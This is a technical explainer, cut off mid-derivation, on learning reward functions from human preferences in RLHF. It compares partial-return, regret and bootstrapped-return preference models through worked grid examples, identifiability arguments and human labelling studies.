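# Learning from human feedback with regret models: scaling beyond tabular and linear settings

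## What the regret model says and why it is hard to use at scale

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number, and normally a person writes the rule that produces it. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, and proposes learning the rule from human judgements. People watched two short video clips of an agent's behaviour, one or two seconds each, and picked the better one. A neural network learned a reward function from their choices, and the agent trained on that function. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks tested. This family of methods is usually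 called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies now use it to fine-tune language models.

People who choose between two clips don't assign rewards to them, so inferring a reward function from their choices requires an assumption about how people choose. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people tend to pick the clip in which the agent collects more reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assumed instead that people tend to pick the clip that departs less from the best possible behaviour. They called the size of that departure regret. Their assumption predicted their human subjects' choices better than the older one, but it makes the reward function much harder to compute.

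### The task, the segments and the loss

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Setting $\gamma = 1$ removes the discounting and keeps the formulas short. This choice suits tasks with terminal states, after which there is no more reward.

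Three quantities describe optimal behaviour. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the total reward to expect from state $s$ onwards if every action from then on is the best available. $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$, good or bad, and behaves optimally afterwards. Their difference is the optimal advantage:

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

This value is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other action, and its magnitude is the expected reward lost by taking that action.

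People compare segments. A segment $\sigma$ is a short run of states and actions, $(s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_n)$, with no rewards attached. Each comparison adds the two segments and a label $\mu = (\mu_1, \mu_2)$ to a dataset. The label is $(1,0)$ if the person preferred the first segment, $(0,1)$ if they preferred the second, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ if they had no preference.

The learner looks for an estimate $\hat r$ of the person's hidden reward function under which the recorded choices are as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the cross-entropy loss,

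$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \big[\, \mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r) \,\big],$$

where the sum runs over all comparisons and $P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r)$ is the probability, under $\hat r$, that a person prefers $\sigma_1$. A confident correct prediction costs little: if the probability was 0.98 and the person did choose that segment, the comparison adds 0.02. If the person chose the other one, it adds about 4. A coin flip adds 0.69 either way.

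The loss is incomplete until $P$ is defined. The preference model is the formula for $P$, and the two assumptions about people differ only in this formula.

### Two formulas for the same choice

Christiano and colleagues filled the blank with partial return, the sum of rewards inside the segment, written $\Sigma_\sigma r$. They made the probability of choosing a segment proportional to the exponential of its partial return. With only two segments on offer, dividing through by one of the exponentials leaves a logistic function of the difference:

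$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\Sigma_{\sigma_1} r - \Sigma_{\sigma_2} r\big), \qquad \text{logistic}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, and the probability rises towards 1 as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues note that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

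Knox and colleagues kept the logistic function and changed what goes into it. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps of what each action gave up,

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \big[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t) \big] = -\sum_{t} A^*(s_t,a_t),$$

and the preference model becomes

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big).$$

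The order inside the brackets flips because less regret is better.

Under the regret model, people still only compare segments, and nobody reports a regret figure. Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, taught them a small delivery game with its rewards expressed in dollars, and then showed each of them 40 to 50 pairs of segments. They could answer left, right, same or can't tell. The model's assumption is that these answers depend on regret, which the learning program computes from its current candidate reward function. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed one group of subjects each segment's regret, but those subjects still only chose between segments, and nobody told them to use the number. That experiment was a proof of concept, since calculating the displayed figure requires the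 reward function that a real project is trying to find.

The word "regret" can mislead because it has an older meaning in online reinforcement learning, where it measures the total reward an algorithm loses while learning by not acting optimally from the start. In a preference model, it measures how far a segment of behaviour falls short of optimal decisions, whoever or whatever produced the segment. It does not refer to the person's feelings. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) connects the two uses through the idea they share, a shortfall against the optimal decision.

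### A worked example on a grid

Knox and colleagues open their paper with a pair of segments on a grid where every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Both segments are two steps long and so have a partial return of −2. The partial return model therefore gives each a 0.5 probability of being preferred, even though one consists entirely of optimal moves and the other entirely of bad ones. A later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), gives their regrets as 0 for the good segment and 4 for the bad one.

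The bad segment's regret of 4 comes from two steps away from the goal, each with a regret of 2. If the segment begins $d$ steps from the goal, $V^* = -d$ there. A step away from the goal has a reward of $-1$ and leaves the agent $d+1$ steps from it, so $Q^* = -1 - (d+1) = -d - 2$. The regret is then $V^* - Q^* = 2$, one unit for the step itself and one for the step needed to undo it. A step towards the goal also has a reward of $-1$, but it shortens the remaining path by 1, so its regret is 0.

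Putting these figures into the regret model gives the good segment a probability of logistic(4 − 0), or about 0.98, of being preferred. This number depends on the scale of the rewards. If the penalty for each step were half as large, the regrets would be 2 and 0 and the probability would be 0.88, although the best route would stay the same. The scale therefore determines how consistently the model assumes people choose, and the learner sets it while fitting $\hat r$. The partial return model gives a probability of 0.5 here at any scale, because the two segments have the same partial return.

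The two models can also predict opposite preferences. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the segment ends just before the crash. In the other segment, a car that was about to crash swerves and escapes with only a scrape. The scrape carries a penalty and the crash lies outside the segment, so the first segment has the higher partial return. It also has the higher regret, so the regret model favours the second.

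### Regret when nothing is left to chance

In the grid, each action leads to one certain next state. Transitions of this kind are deterministic, and under them regret takes a simpler form. The value of taking action $a_t$ is then just the reward it brings plus the value of the state it leads to, $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$. The regret of one step is

$$V^*(s_t) - \big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})\big].$$

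Add up these terms along a segment and every state in the middle appears twice, once with a plus sign as the start of a step and once with a minus sign as the end of the step before. Those pairs cancel. What remains is

$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big(\Sigma_\sigma r + V^*(s_n)\big),$$

where the subscript $d$ marks the deterministic case. So regret is what the agent could have expected at the start, minus what it collected along the way and can still expect at the end. For the bad segment on the grid, starting at distance $d$ and ending at $d+2$, this gives $-d - (-2 - d - 2) = 4$ again.

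Partial return is one of the three terms in the formula, and it leaves out the other two, which are the values of the segment's first and last states. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that if both segments start in the same state, the start value drops out of the comparison, leaving only the partial return and the value of the end state.

With a discount factor below 1, each step's regret gets the weight $\gamma^t$ and the cancellation still works, giving $V^*(s_0) - (\sum_t \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^n V^*(s_n))$. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, consider a task whose only reward is 1 at the goal. Two segments that both stop short of the goal have the same partial return, zero, even if one moves towards the goal and the other away. The regret model can tell them apart, but if the episode ends at the goal, this depends on $\gamma$ being less than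 1. Without discounting, a late arrival is worth as much as an early one, so a detour has no regret. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a step in the wrong direction from a state five steps from the goal has a regret of about 0.11.

### Regret when chance intervenes

Deterministic regret goes wrong once luck enters, and a lottery ticket shows how. Suppose a ticket costs 2 and pays 100 with a probability of 1 in 100. On average it returns 1, so buying it loses 1. The best decision is not to buy, and the optimal value at the counter is 0. Three segments are possible:

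| Segment | Partial return | Deterministic formula | General regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys and loses | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Buys and wins | 98 | −98 | 1 |

The segment with the winning ticket has by far the highest partial return. The deterministic regret formula also ranks it best and assigns the purchase a negative regret, as though the buyer had done better than optimally. A learner that takes a preference for this segment at face value can conclude that buying tickets is a good idea.

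Knox and colleagues fixed this by removing the effect of luck from regret. They measure the luck in a transition as the value of the actual outcome minus its expected value, $[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})] - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$. This is 98 − (−1) = 99 for the winner and −2 − (−1) = −1 for the loser. Adding it to the step's deterministic regret cancels the terms that depend on the outcome and leaves $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)$, the general form of regret. Both buyers now have a regret of 1, because they made the same decision. General regret is also the average of deterministic regret over the possible outcomes. Deterministic regret is 2 in 99 cases out of 100 and −98 in the other, so the mean is 1.

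After this correction, an optimal segment always has zero regret and any other segment has positive regret, regardless of chance. However, the general model gives the winning and losing segments a probability of 0.5 each, while many people would prefer the winning one. Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge by either decisions or outcomes, depending on how they are trained and asked. They noted that the deterministic formula might better fit people who judge by outcomes, even when those outcomes depend on chance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues later named this formula the change-in-expected-return model when it is used in that setting. Without chance, it is identical to the regret model.

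The regret model also coincides with partial return under narrower conditions, when transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state and end in a terminal state. The start values then cancel and the end values are zero, so the difference in regret is the difference in summed reward. Two complete plays of a puzzle from the same opening position would meet these conditions, but the comparisons people usually make in robot control would not, because they use clips from the middle of a robot's operation.

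### Why the older model persists

*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) calls partial return and regret the "two mainstream preference models", but partial return has always been more common. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (August 2026) write that most of the literature assumes it. They criticise partial return because it ignores where a segment ends up, and regret because a person who does not know the optimal policy cannot estimate how far a segment departs from it. Their own formula takes the rewards inside a segment and adds a rough estimate of how well the policy shown in the segment will do afterwards. Knox and colleagues had already acknowledged that the regret model assumes people can judge departures from the optimal policy, and they expected this assumption to hold less well where people have less expertise.

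The other reason is that the partial return model is simple to train. The learner uses $\hat r$ to compute a reward for each step, sums the rewards in each segment, and adjusts $\hat r$ so that the difference between the two sums fits the label. Only the rewards inside the two segments matter. This works just as well when $\hat r$ is a large neural network that takes a game screen as input, which is how Christiano and colleagues could apply it to Atari in 2017.

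Regret depends on rewards that appear in neither of the segments being compared. Suppose two roads lead from a depot to a customer, a plain road of four cells and a brick road of three, and a segment shows a van taking its first step along the plain road. If $\hat r$ gives every cell a reward of $-1$, the brick road is the best route, with a total reward of $-3$ against $-4$, and the van's step has a regret of 1. Suppose another comparison in the dataset then leads the learner to lower its estimated reward for each brick cell to $-2$. The brick road's total falls to $-6$, so the plain road becomes the best route. The regret of the van's step falls to 0, even though the segment contains no brick cells and the estimated reward for the step itself has not changed.

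Calculating regret exactly therefore requires finding the optimal behaviour for $\hat r$ before scoring any comparison, and finding it again each time training changes $\hat r$. On a grid of a hundred cells, like the one in Knox and colleagues' human study, this is inconvenient but manageable, because a computer can sweep through all the cells, updating each value from its neighbours' until the values converge. A robot with a camera has no list of states to sweep through, and finding good behaviour for one reward function can take a full run of reinforcement learning. Repeating that run for every update of the reward estimate is infeasible.

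Knox and colleagues knew of this difficulty but did not think it justified staying with partial return. They compared their situation to inverse reinforcement learning, the older problem of inferring a reward function from demonstrations. Its first algorithms also solved an entire MDP in each round of learning, but later ones need less computation. In their own experiments, Knox and colleagues avoided the repeated solving by using successor features, which are stored summaries of how a fixed set of policies behaves. A weighted sum of these features gives the policies' values under a new reward function.

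In 2023, Hejna and colleagues, including Knox and Scott Niekum, two of the regret model's originators, called the existing regret-based algorithms brittle because they had to estimate gradients with respect to "a moving reward function". The only approximation anyone had tried used successor features. It also required a correct representation of the person's reward, either tabular, with a separate entry for each case, or linear, a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. The algorithms had run only in simple grid worlds, and Hejna and colleagues said they appeared unsuitable for anything more complex.

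## Checking that the regret model fits the task and the people

Regret takes far more computation than partial return, so using it requires a reason. One possible reason is that choices based on regret contain information that choices based on partial return lack. Another is that people actually choose based on regret. Knox and colleagues proved a theorem about the first and ran a study with people on the second.

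### What unlimited preferences reveal

Suppose a labeller follows a preference model exactly and labels every possible pair of segments of some fixed length infinitely often. A learner then picks any reward function and discount factor that minimise the cross-entropy loss on those labels. Knox and colleagues call the preference model identifiable if the learner's pick always has the same set of optimal policies as the hidden reward function and discount factor, whatever the task and the segment length. The reward values can differ.

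The regret model is provably identifiable. The result holds without the logistic formula, as long as the labeller picks the segment with less regret more than half the time and picks each segment equally often when the regrets are equal. This includes a labeller who always picks the segment with less regret.

The proof starts from the loss. If the labeller prefers one segment of a pair 70% of the time, the loss on that pair is lowest when the learner also predicts 70%. The hidden reward function predicts the right frequency for every pair, so any other reward function that reaches the minimum loss must make the same predictions.

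Those predictions rank the segments, because a probability above 0.5 means less regret. So the learned reward function and the hidden one put all the segments in the same order. The top-ranked segments have zero regret, the lowest possible, and a segment has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal. From any state, an agent can take any optimal action and continue optimally, so every optimal action appears in some top-ranked segment, and no other action does. The top-ranked segments therefore determine all the optimal actions in every state, so two reward functions that produce the same ranking have the same optimal policies.

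This argument depends on every condition of the theorem. If some state never appears in the comparisons, the labels contain no direct evidence about what to do there. With few labels, the learner can estimate the frequencies only roughly. The learner must also be free to choose any reward function. A reward function that is linear in a few features, or a neural network of limited size, may be unable to reproduce every frequency, and the best compromise may have different optimal policies. The theorem concerns what the labels contain, assuming the labeller follows regret, and doesn't cover how to find the minimum, which is the computationally demanding part.

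### How partial return loses information

Partial return has no such guarantee, and Knox and colleagues found several kinds of task where it fails. In the simplest, an agent chooses once between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky action that is equally likely to win or lose. Losing has a reward of −10. If winning has a reward of 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should take it. If winning has a reward of 9, the risky action is worth −0.5 on average, so the agent should choose the safe action.

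| Reward for winning | Best action | Order by partial return | Order by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Risky | Win, safe, lose | Win and lose tie, then safe |
| 9 | Safe | Win, safe, lose | Safe, then win and lose tie |

A labeller who always picks the higher partial return gives the same answers in both versions of the task, so the learner cannot identify the best action from any number of these labels. A labeller who follows regret gives different answers in the two versions because, in utility theory terms, this labeller ranks gambles rather than just outcomes. A ranking of gambles also shows how much better one outcome is than another.

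This failure occurs only if the labeller is perfectly consistent. If the labels follow the logistic formula, the error rate reveals the size of the reward. The labeller would choose the safe segment over the winning one about once in 60,000 comparisons if winning is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Unlimited labels would be enough to distinguish the two rewards, but nobody could collect enough labels in practice. Knox and colleagues also object in principle. Noise usually represents human error, and they call it "an undesirable crutch" to rely on people making errors in exactly the right proportions.

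As with the lottery ticket, a labeller whose preferences follow regret has to be indifferent between winning and losing. The deterministic formula for regret ranks the three segments in the same order as partial return, so it fails in the same way. When a task involves a lot of chance, the theorem helps only if people judge decisions and ignore luck.

Partial return can also cause trouble when luck plays no part. Suppose an agent can leave a room by an exit with a reward of −10, or by a longer route of two steps with a reward of −4 each. The longer route is better, at −8 in total. If each of its steps had a reward of −6, the total would be −12 and the exit would be better. But if people compare single steps, a step on the longer route beats the exit in both cases, so the labels again stay the same while the best action changes. Knox and colleagues describe how to build such a task for any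 fixed segment length.

A more common problem arises when episodes can end at different times. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward for every step raises the partial return of a segment of length $n$ by $c \times n$. When two segments have equal length, the increases cancel, so every preference probability stays the same, with or without noise, but the best policy may change. In the grid where each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, adding 2 makes each step worth +1, and the best policy becomes staying away from the goal forever. Partial return labels on such segments can't distinguish these two reward functions, but regret labels can, because the change turns good moves into bad ones and so changes the order of the segments.

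When every episode has the same length, the constant does no harm, and Knox and colleagues suggest this may be partly why researchers so often force episodes to a fixed length. Another remedy is to include comparisons in which one segment reaches the end early, because that segment contains fewer rewarded steps and the constant no longer cancels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught a group of people to compare segments by partial return. They learned to do so, but the reward functions fitted to their labels often led to poor behaviour. Results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one segment reached the goal early and the other didn't finish.

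Preference labels can also lack information about the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose one action has a reward of 1, while another has no immediate reward but leads to a state where the next step has a reward of 2. The second action is worth 1.8 if $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.8 if $\gamma = 0.4$, so the best action depends on $\gamma$. The partial return of a one-step segment is just its immediate reward, which is not discounted. Labels based on the partial return of one-step segments therefore contain no information about $\gamma$, and whoever trains the agent has to supply it. Regret depends on $\gamma$ even for a single step, through $V^*$ and $Q^*$.

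### How people chose in the delivery game

All of this describes ideal labellers. To find out how real people choose, Knox and colleagues used their delivery game, in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Each move subtracts 1 from the score on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some cells contain a coin, which adds 1, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the episode. The researchers designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to work out the best route from most cells. This design somewhat conflicts with the regret model's assumption that people recognise optimal behaviour.

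The researchers recruited 143 people and kept the data from 50. They dropped 58 for low scores on a test of the rules, and another 35 who at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. This left 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs of segments.

The researchers then gave each preference model the true reward function, fitted only its scale, and measured how well it predicted preferences not used in the fitting. Besides partial return and regret, they tested a weighted sum of the start state's value, the partial return and the end state's value, with the weights fitted to the data.

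| Preference model | Mean loss on held-back preferences |
|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Fitted mixture | 0.548 |

The regret model's loss of 0.573 is roughly what a model would get by always giving the recorded answer a probability of 0.56, and the equivalent probability for partial return is 0.54. Neither model predicts individual answers well, partly because each answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69 under any of these models. But the mixture sets a limit on how well the three quantities can predict answers in this kind of formula, and regret gets about five-sixths of the way from a coin flip to that limit, while partial return gets halfway. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done in their Atari and robot experiments, improved none of the models.

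The regret model's advantage could come from something else that varies with the state values. Knox and colleagues therefore also looked at groups of segment pairs in which the difference in partial return was constant. Within those groups, people still tended to prefer the segment in which the van's position improved more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

The fitted weights show where people depart from the regret model. Because the game is deterministic, the regret model gives a weight of −1 to the start state's value, 1 to partial return and 1 to the end state's value. The partial return model's weights are 0, 1 and 0. The fitted weights, scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. People gave the van's end state almost as much weight as the regret model predicts, but gave its start state only about half as much.

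That leaves a bias towards good locations. Under the fitted weights, a segment that starts and ends close to the destination gets extra credit however well the van drives, and a skilful recovery from a bad position gets too little. Poor estimates of the state values probably don't explain this, because they should have reduced the end state's weight too. It seems more likely that people partly forget to allow for the starting position. In a task without chance, the problem is easy to avoid by comparing only segments that start in the same state, because the start values then cancel whatever weight people give them.

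### How much the delivery study can support

Only about a third of the recruits ended up in the data, so the filter may have favoured the regret model. The rule about sheep probably didn't, since a crash carries a penalty of 50 within the segment and both models predict that people will avoid it. The test of the rules is a little more worrying, because two of its seven questions asked whether driving into a roadblock or onto brick could ever be a good choice, and the right answer was yes. People who get these right have thought about trade-offs along a route, as the regret model assumes people do.

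The choice of pairs also affects the size of the gap. Knox and colleagues formed nearly 30 million pairs of three-step segments and drew many of their comparisons from pairs on which the two models disagree. This is a sensible way to tell the models apart, but the difference between 0.620 and 0.573 therefore describes an unusual set of comparisons. The researchers later added pairs with early endings to help partial return. Without these pairs, the reward functions learned under partial return led to worse behaviour than random driving.

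The later experiments of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide better evidence on this point. Each had a control group who weren't taught any preference model and who answered a neutral question such as "Which path do you prefer?" In two of the experiments, most of the segments consisted of random moves, and both segments in a pair began in the same state. One control group picked the segment with less regret 69% of the time and the one with the higher partial return 54% of the time. In the other, the figures were 70% and 55%. For a control group in a different game, with a spaceship and different rewards, they were 73% and 60%. So regret's advantage doesn't depend on handpicked pairs or on the details of the delivery game. However, these control groups had only nine or ten people each, and largely the same researchers ran the experiments.

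The tasks are also very simple. The player sees the whole map, the segments last three steps, and the researchers have taught everyone the true rewards. The original study involved no chance, which makes the formula based on outcomes identical to general regret, so it couldn't show whether people judge decisions or expected outcomes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this by adding tunnels that send the van to a random other tunnel. In the control group, the formula based on outcomes predicted 68% of the answers and general regret predicted 66%. That is too close to settle the matter, and the identifiability theorem applies only to general regret. The regret model is therefore much less well tested on tasks full of chance events than on deterministic ones. Video clips of a simulated robot are a further step from cartoon vans, since people watching them can't count how much reward a move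 loses.

### Steering people towards a model

If people don't quite follow the model, one can change the model or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach. Without changing the rewards, they tested whether displays, training or a different question would make people's choices conform to a particular preference model. Their main test was whether the steered group's answers had a lower cross-entropy loss under the chosen model than the control group's. The table below gives their second measure, which is easier to read. It is the share of answers in which the person picked the segment that the chosen model ranks higher.

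| Method | People per group | Agreement with partial return, control → steered | Agreement with regret, control → steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the figure for each segment | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train people, then switch games | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

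Showing people the regret or partial return of each segment moved their preferences strongly toward whichever measure they saw. People can evidently apply either measure if someone calculates it for them, but a real project can't calculate it without the true reward function.

In the training experiment, people did the arithmetic themselves. One group learned to work out the "score so far", which is partial return. Another learned to work out the "biggest possible final score", which is partial return plus the value of the end state. This sum is equivalent to regret in this game because the segments in each pair started in the same state and the game involved no chance. After a worked example, the subjects practised on pairs from other maps, with feedback on whether their answers were correct. They then labelled 50 pairs each without feedback. Both kinds of training had a statistically significant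 effect.

Subjects also rated how much they agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.3 among those who learned the regret rule and 4.2 among those who learned the partial return rule. People could apply partial return when told to, but many of them didn't think it picked the better path.

To give feedback during training, the researchers again needed the true rewards. A real project could train people on a toy task with known rewards and then have them label its actual task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues imitated this by training people on the delivery game and then moving them to the spaceship game. Those who had learned partial return kept using it, but those who had learned regret answered no differently from the control group. The regret group also found it harder to concentrate (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale of difficulty) and felt less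 able to work out the figure they had learned (4.6 against 6.0 on a seven-point scale of ability). The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a second game was too tiring. They also point out that the control group already agreed with regret fairly often, which left less room for improvement. Although the regret group's labels fitted the regret model no better than the control group's, the reward functions learned from them led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

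Changing the question is the easiest method, and it requires no knowledge of the reward. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on agreement with regret. In the game with tunnels, the same question lowered agreement with regret from 66% to 61%, also not a significant change. The researchers wrote another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", to favour the formula based on expected outcomes, but it unexpectedly made the answers significantly more likely under the regret model.

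All these figures, except perhaps those in the first row of the table, warrant some caution. The statistical tests treat each label as a separate observation, but ten people supplied all the labels in a group, so a few unusual people could change the result. The researchers also removed many subjects for poor comprehension or inattention. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from both the control group and the partial return group, but only one of 11 from the regret group. The regret training may have taught people the game better, but whatever the cause, the groups were not filtered equally.

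No method here has reliably improved on a neutral question for someone who wants labels that follow regret and doesn't know the true reward. But answers to the neutral question already agreed with regret about 70% of the time in the deterministic games with segments that shared a start state. Training people on a practice task still seems worth a pilot, especially with instructions that rely less on calculation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, since the untrained groups already seemed to do something like that.

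### When people are wrong about what is optimal

In the delivery game, everyone could see the map and knew the rules. In a harder task, a person may not know what the best behaviour is or what the agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) proposes that people compare actions with what they believe the agent will do next. Their choices would then reflect $A^{\pi}$, the advantage measured against some imagined policy $\pi$, instead of the optimal advantage $A^*$. The paper's human study supports this: changing people's beliefs about the agent's abilities produced a statistically significant change in their preferences.

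Judging segments against an imperfect policy would undermine the identifiability proof. A good action can have a positive advantage over such a policy, so the best segments no longer share a score of zero. A learner that assumes optimal advantages can't reproduce positive scores with any reward function, because optimal advantages never exceed zero.

It isn't even clear that people should judge by true optimality. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* gives an example with two partial paths, one slower and further from optimal than the other. If training on a preference for the faster path would produce an agent that goes wrong later, the labeller should prefer the slower one. The paper argues that labellers should judge by a standard related to the best policy that training could produce from the available comparisons. This is a reasonable goal, but it is hard to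 follow because labellers would have to know how training will turn out.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) raises a different objection, that regret mixes up what people want with what they believe about the world. In its example, a robot on a grid has to reach a treasure on the right. A person compares a segment in which the robot steps to the left edge with one in which it takes two steps towards the treasure. Someone who wrongly thinks that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right will prefer the first segment. Suppose the learner knows the real map and assumes that the person is judging departures from optimal behaviour on it. The learner can then make the step into this dead end optimal only by placing a large reward there. The learner therefore mistakes the person's false belief for a goal, and the robot heads for the dead end.

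Marklund and Van Roy propose to score a segment by its bootstrapped return,

$$\Sigma_\sigma r + V(s_n),$$

and put the difference between two scores into the same logistic function as before. Here $V$ is the person's own estimate of what will follow from the last state. It doesn't have to be correct, and the learner fits it to the labels together with $r$. In the example, the learner can explain the choice by a high $V$ at the left edge and leave the reward there alone. The labels can separate $r$ from $V$ because the reward counts for every step, while $V$ counts only for the state where a segment stops.

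The formula also avoids the main computational problem with regret, which is having to find optimal behaviour for the current reward estimate. The learner instead fits $V$ as another function, for example with a neural network. Assmus, Zhang and Ying's more recent formula has a similar form.

Marklund and Van Roy support their model with a theorem that rests on two assumptions. The first is that some reward function describes the person's preferences over endless futures. The second is that the person imagines how each segment will continue, under some policy and some rules for how the world works, and prefers the segment whose imagined future is better. Under the imagined rules, the starting point must also not affect how often each state occurs in the long run. Given these assumptions, any pair $(r, V)$ that matches all the person's choices between segments contains a reward function that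 matches the person's real goals, however wrong the imagined rules are. A fatal crash doesn't directly meet the long-run condition because its effects never fade, but adding fictitious states can extend the theorem to some cases that its assumptions seem to exclude.

They tested the idea on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew that the robot couldn't pass through walls, and the other believed that the grid wrapped around. The learner recovered the shared reward function from either set of choices, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but needed about 15,000 comparisons. That is eight times as many as Knox and colleagues collected in total, for a grid a quarter of the size. The two studies measured success differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a bootstrapped return learner needs more comparisons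 than a regret learner, because it has to infer the values from labels instead of working them out from a known map. Learning was even slower when the values were large compared with the rewards. It was faster when both segments ended in the same state, because then $V$ cancels.

Which model is safer depends on how people really choose. Marklund and Van Roy worked out whether a learner with unlimited labels would recover a person's goals in each case, assuming that the learner knows how the environment works:

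| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By regret, with mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The successes for partial return don't contradict its earlier failures, because this analysis concerns endless tasks, where adding a constant to the reward is harmless. The failure of regret in the top row can be reproduced with two states, one good and one bad, and actions to stay or move. In the good state, staying has a slightly negative reward and moving has a reward of zero. In the bad state, every action has a reward of −1. A person who compares single steps by partial return slightly prefers moving out of the good state to staying in it. A regret learner therefore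 treats moving as the better decision and sends the agent to the bad state.

On this table the bootstrapped return model is never worse than the others. But it does not help if people judge by regret and have false beliefs, which seems the most likely case if Knox and colleagues are right about how people choose. The model also leaves out the start state, which people in the delivery study counted at about half its full weight. Marklund and Van Roy note that adding a separate term for the start state would make deterministic regret a special case of their formula.

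Proponents of the regret model have said little in direct reply. Knox and colleagues had already tried a formula that combined the partial return with the optimal value of the end state but left out the start state's value. They found that regret worked as well or better for learning rewards. However, their end values assumed correct beliefs, so this didn't test the objection. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that their formula based on expected outcomes is closely related to bootstrapped return, and that it assumes an optimal policy and a labeller who knows how the environment works. They leave studying bootstrapped return to future work. A useful experiment would give people false beliefs about a game, as Marklund and Van Roy did with their simulated people, and check which formula predicts their choices.

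## Computing the gradient while the reward estimate changes

Once the regret model seems to fit, the learner searches for a reward function that minimises the cross-entropy loss under it, usually by gradient descent. It calculates how a small change in each parameter of the reward estimate would affect the loss, adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this thousands of times. Under the regret model, each update can also change the optimal behaviour that the next update depends on.

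### The gradient for one comparison

Let $w$ stand for the parameters of the reward estimate $\hat r_w$, which could be a handful of weights or the millions of numbers in a neural network. Both preference models give the first segment a probability of $P = \text{logistic}(z)$, and they differ only in $z$. Differentiating the loss on one comparison gives

$$\nabla_w \text{loss} = (P - \mu_1)\,\nabla_w z.$$

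The factor $P - \mu_1$ is the prediction error. If the person chose the first segment and the model had given it a probability of 0.98, the factor is −0.02 and the comparison barely changes the estimate. If the model had given it a probability of 0.1, the factor is −0.9.

Under partial return, $z$ is the difference between two sums of estimated rewards, so

$$\nabla_w z = \sum_{\sigma_1} \gamma^t\, \nabla_w \hat r_w(s_t,a_t) - \sum_{\sigma_2} \gamma^t\, \nabla_w \hat r_w(s_t,a_t).$$

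Every term comes from a step inside one of the two segments, so standard software can compute this gradient without any planning.

Under regret, the same calculation gives

$$\nabla_w z = \sum_{\sigma_1} \gamma^t \big[\nabla_w Q^*(s_t,a_t) - \nabla_w V^*(s_t)\big] - \sum_{\sigma_2} \gamma^t \big[\nabla_w Q^*(s_t,a_t) - \nabla_w V^*(s_t)\big],$$

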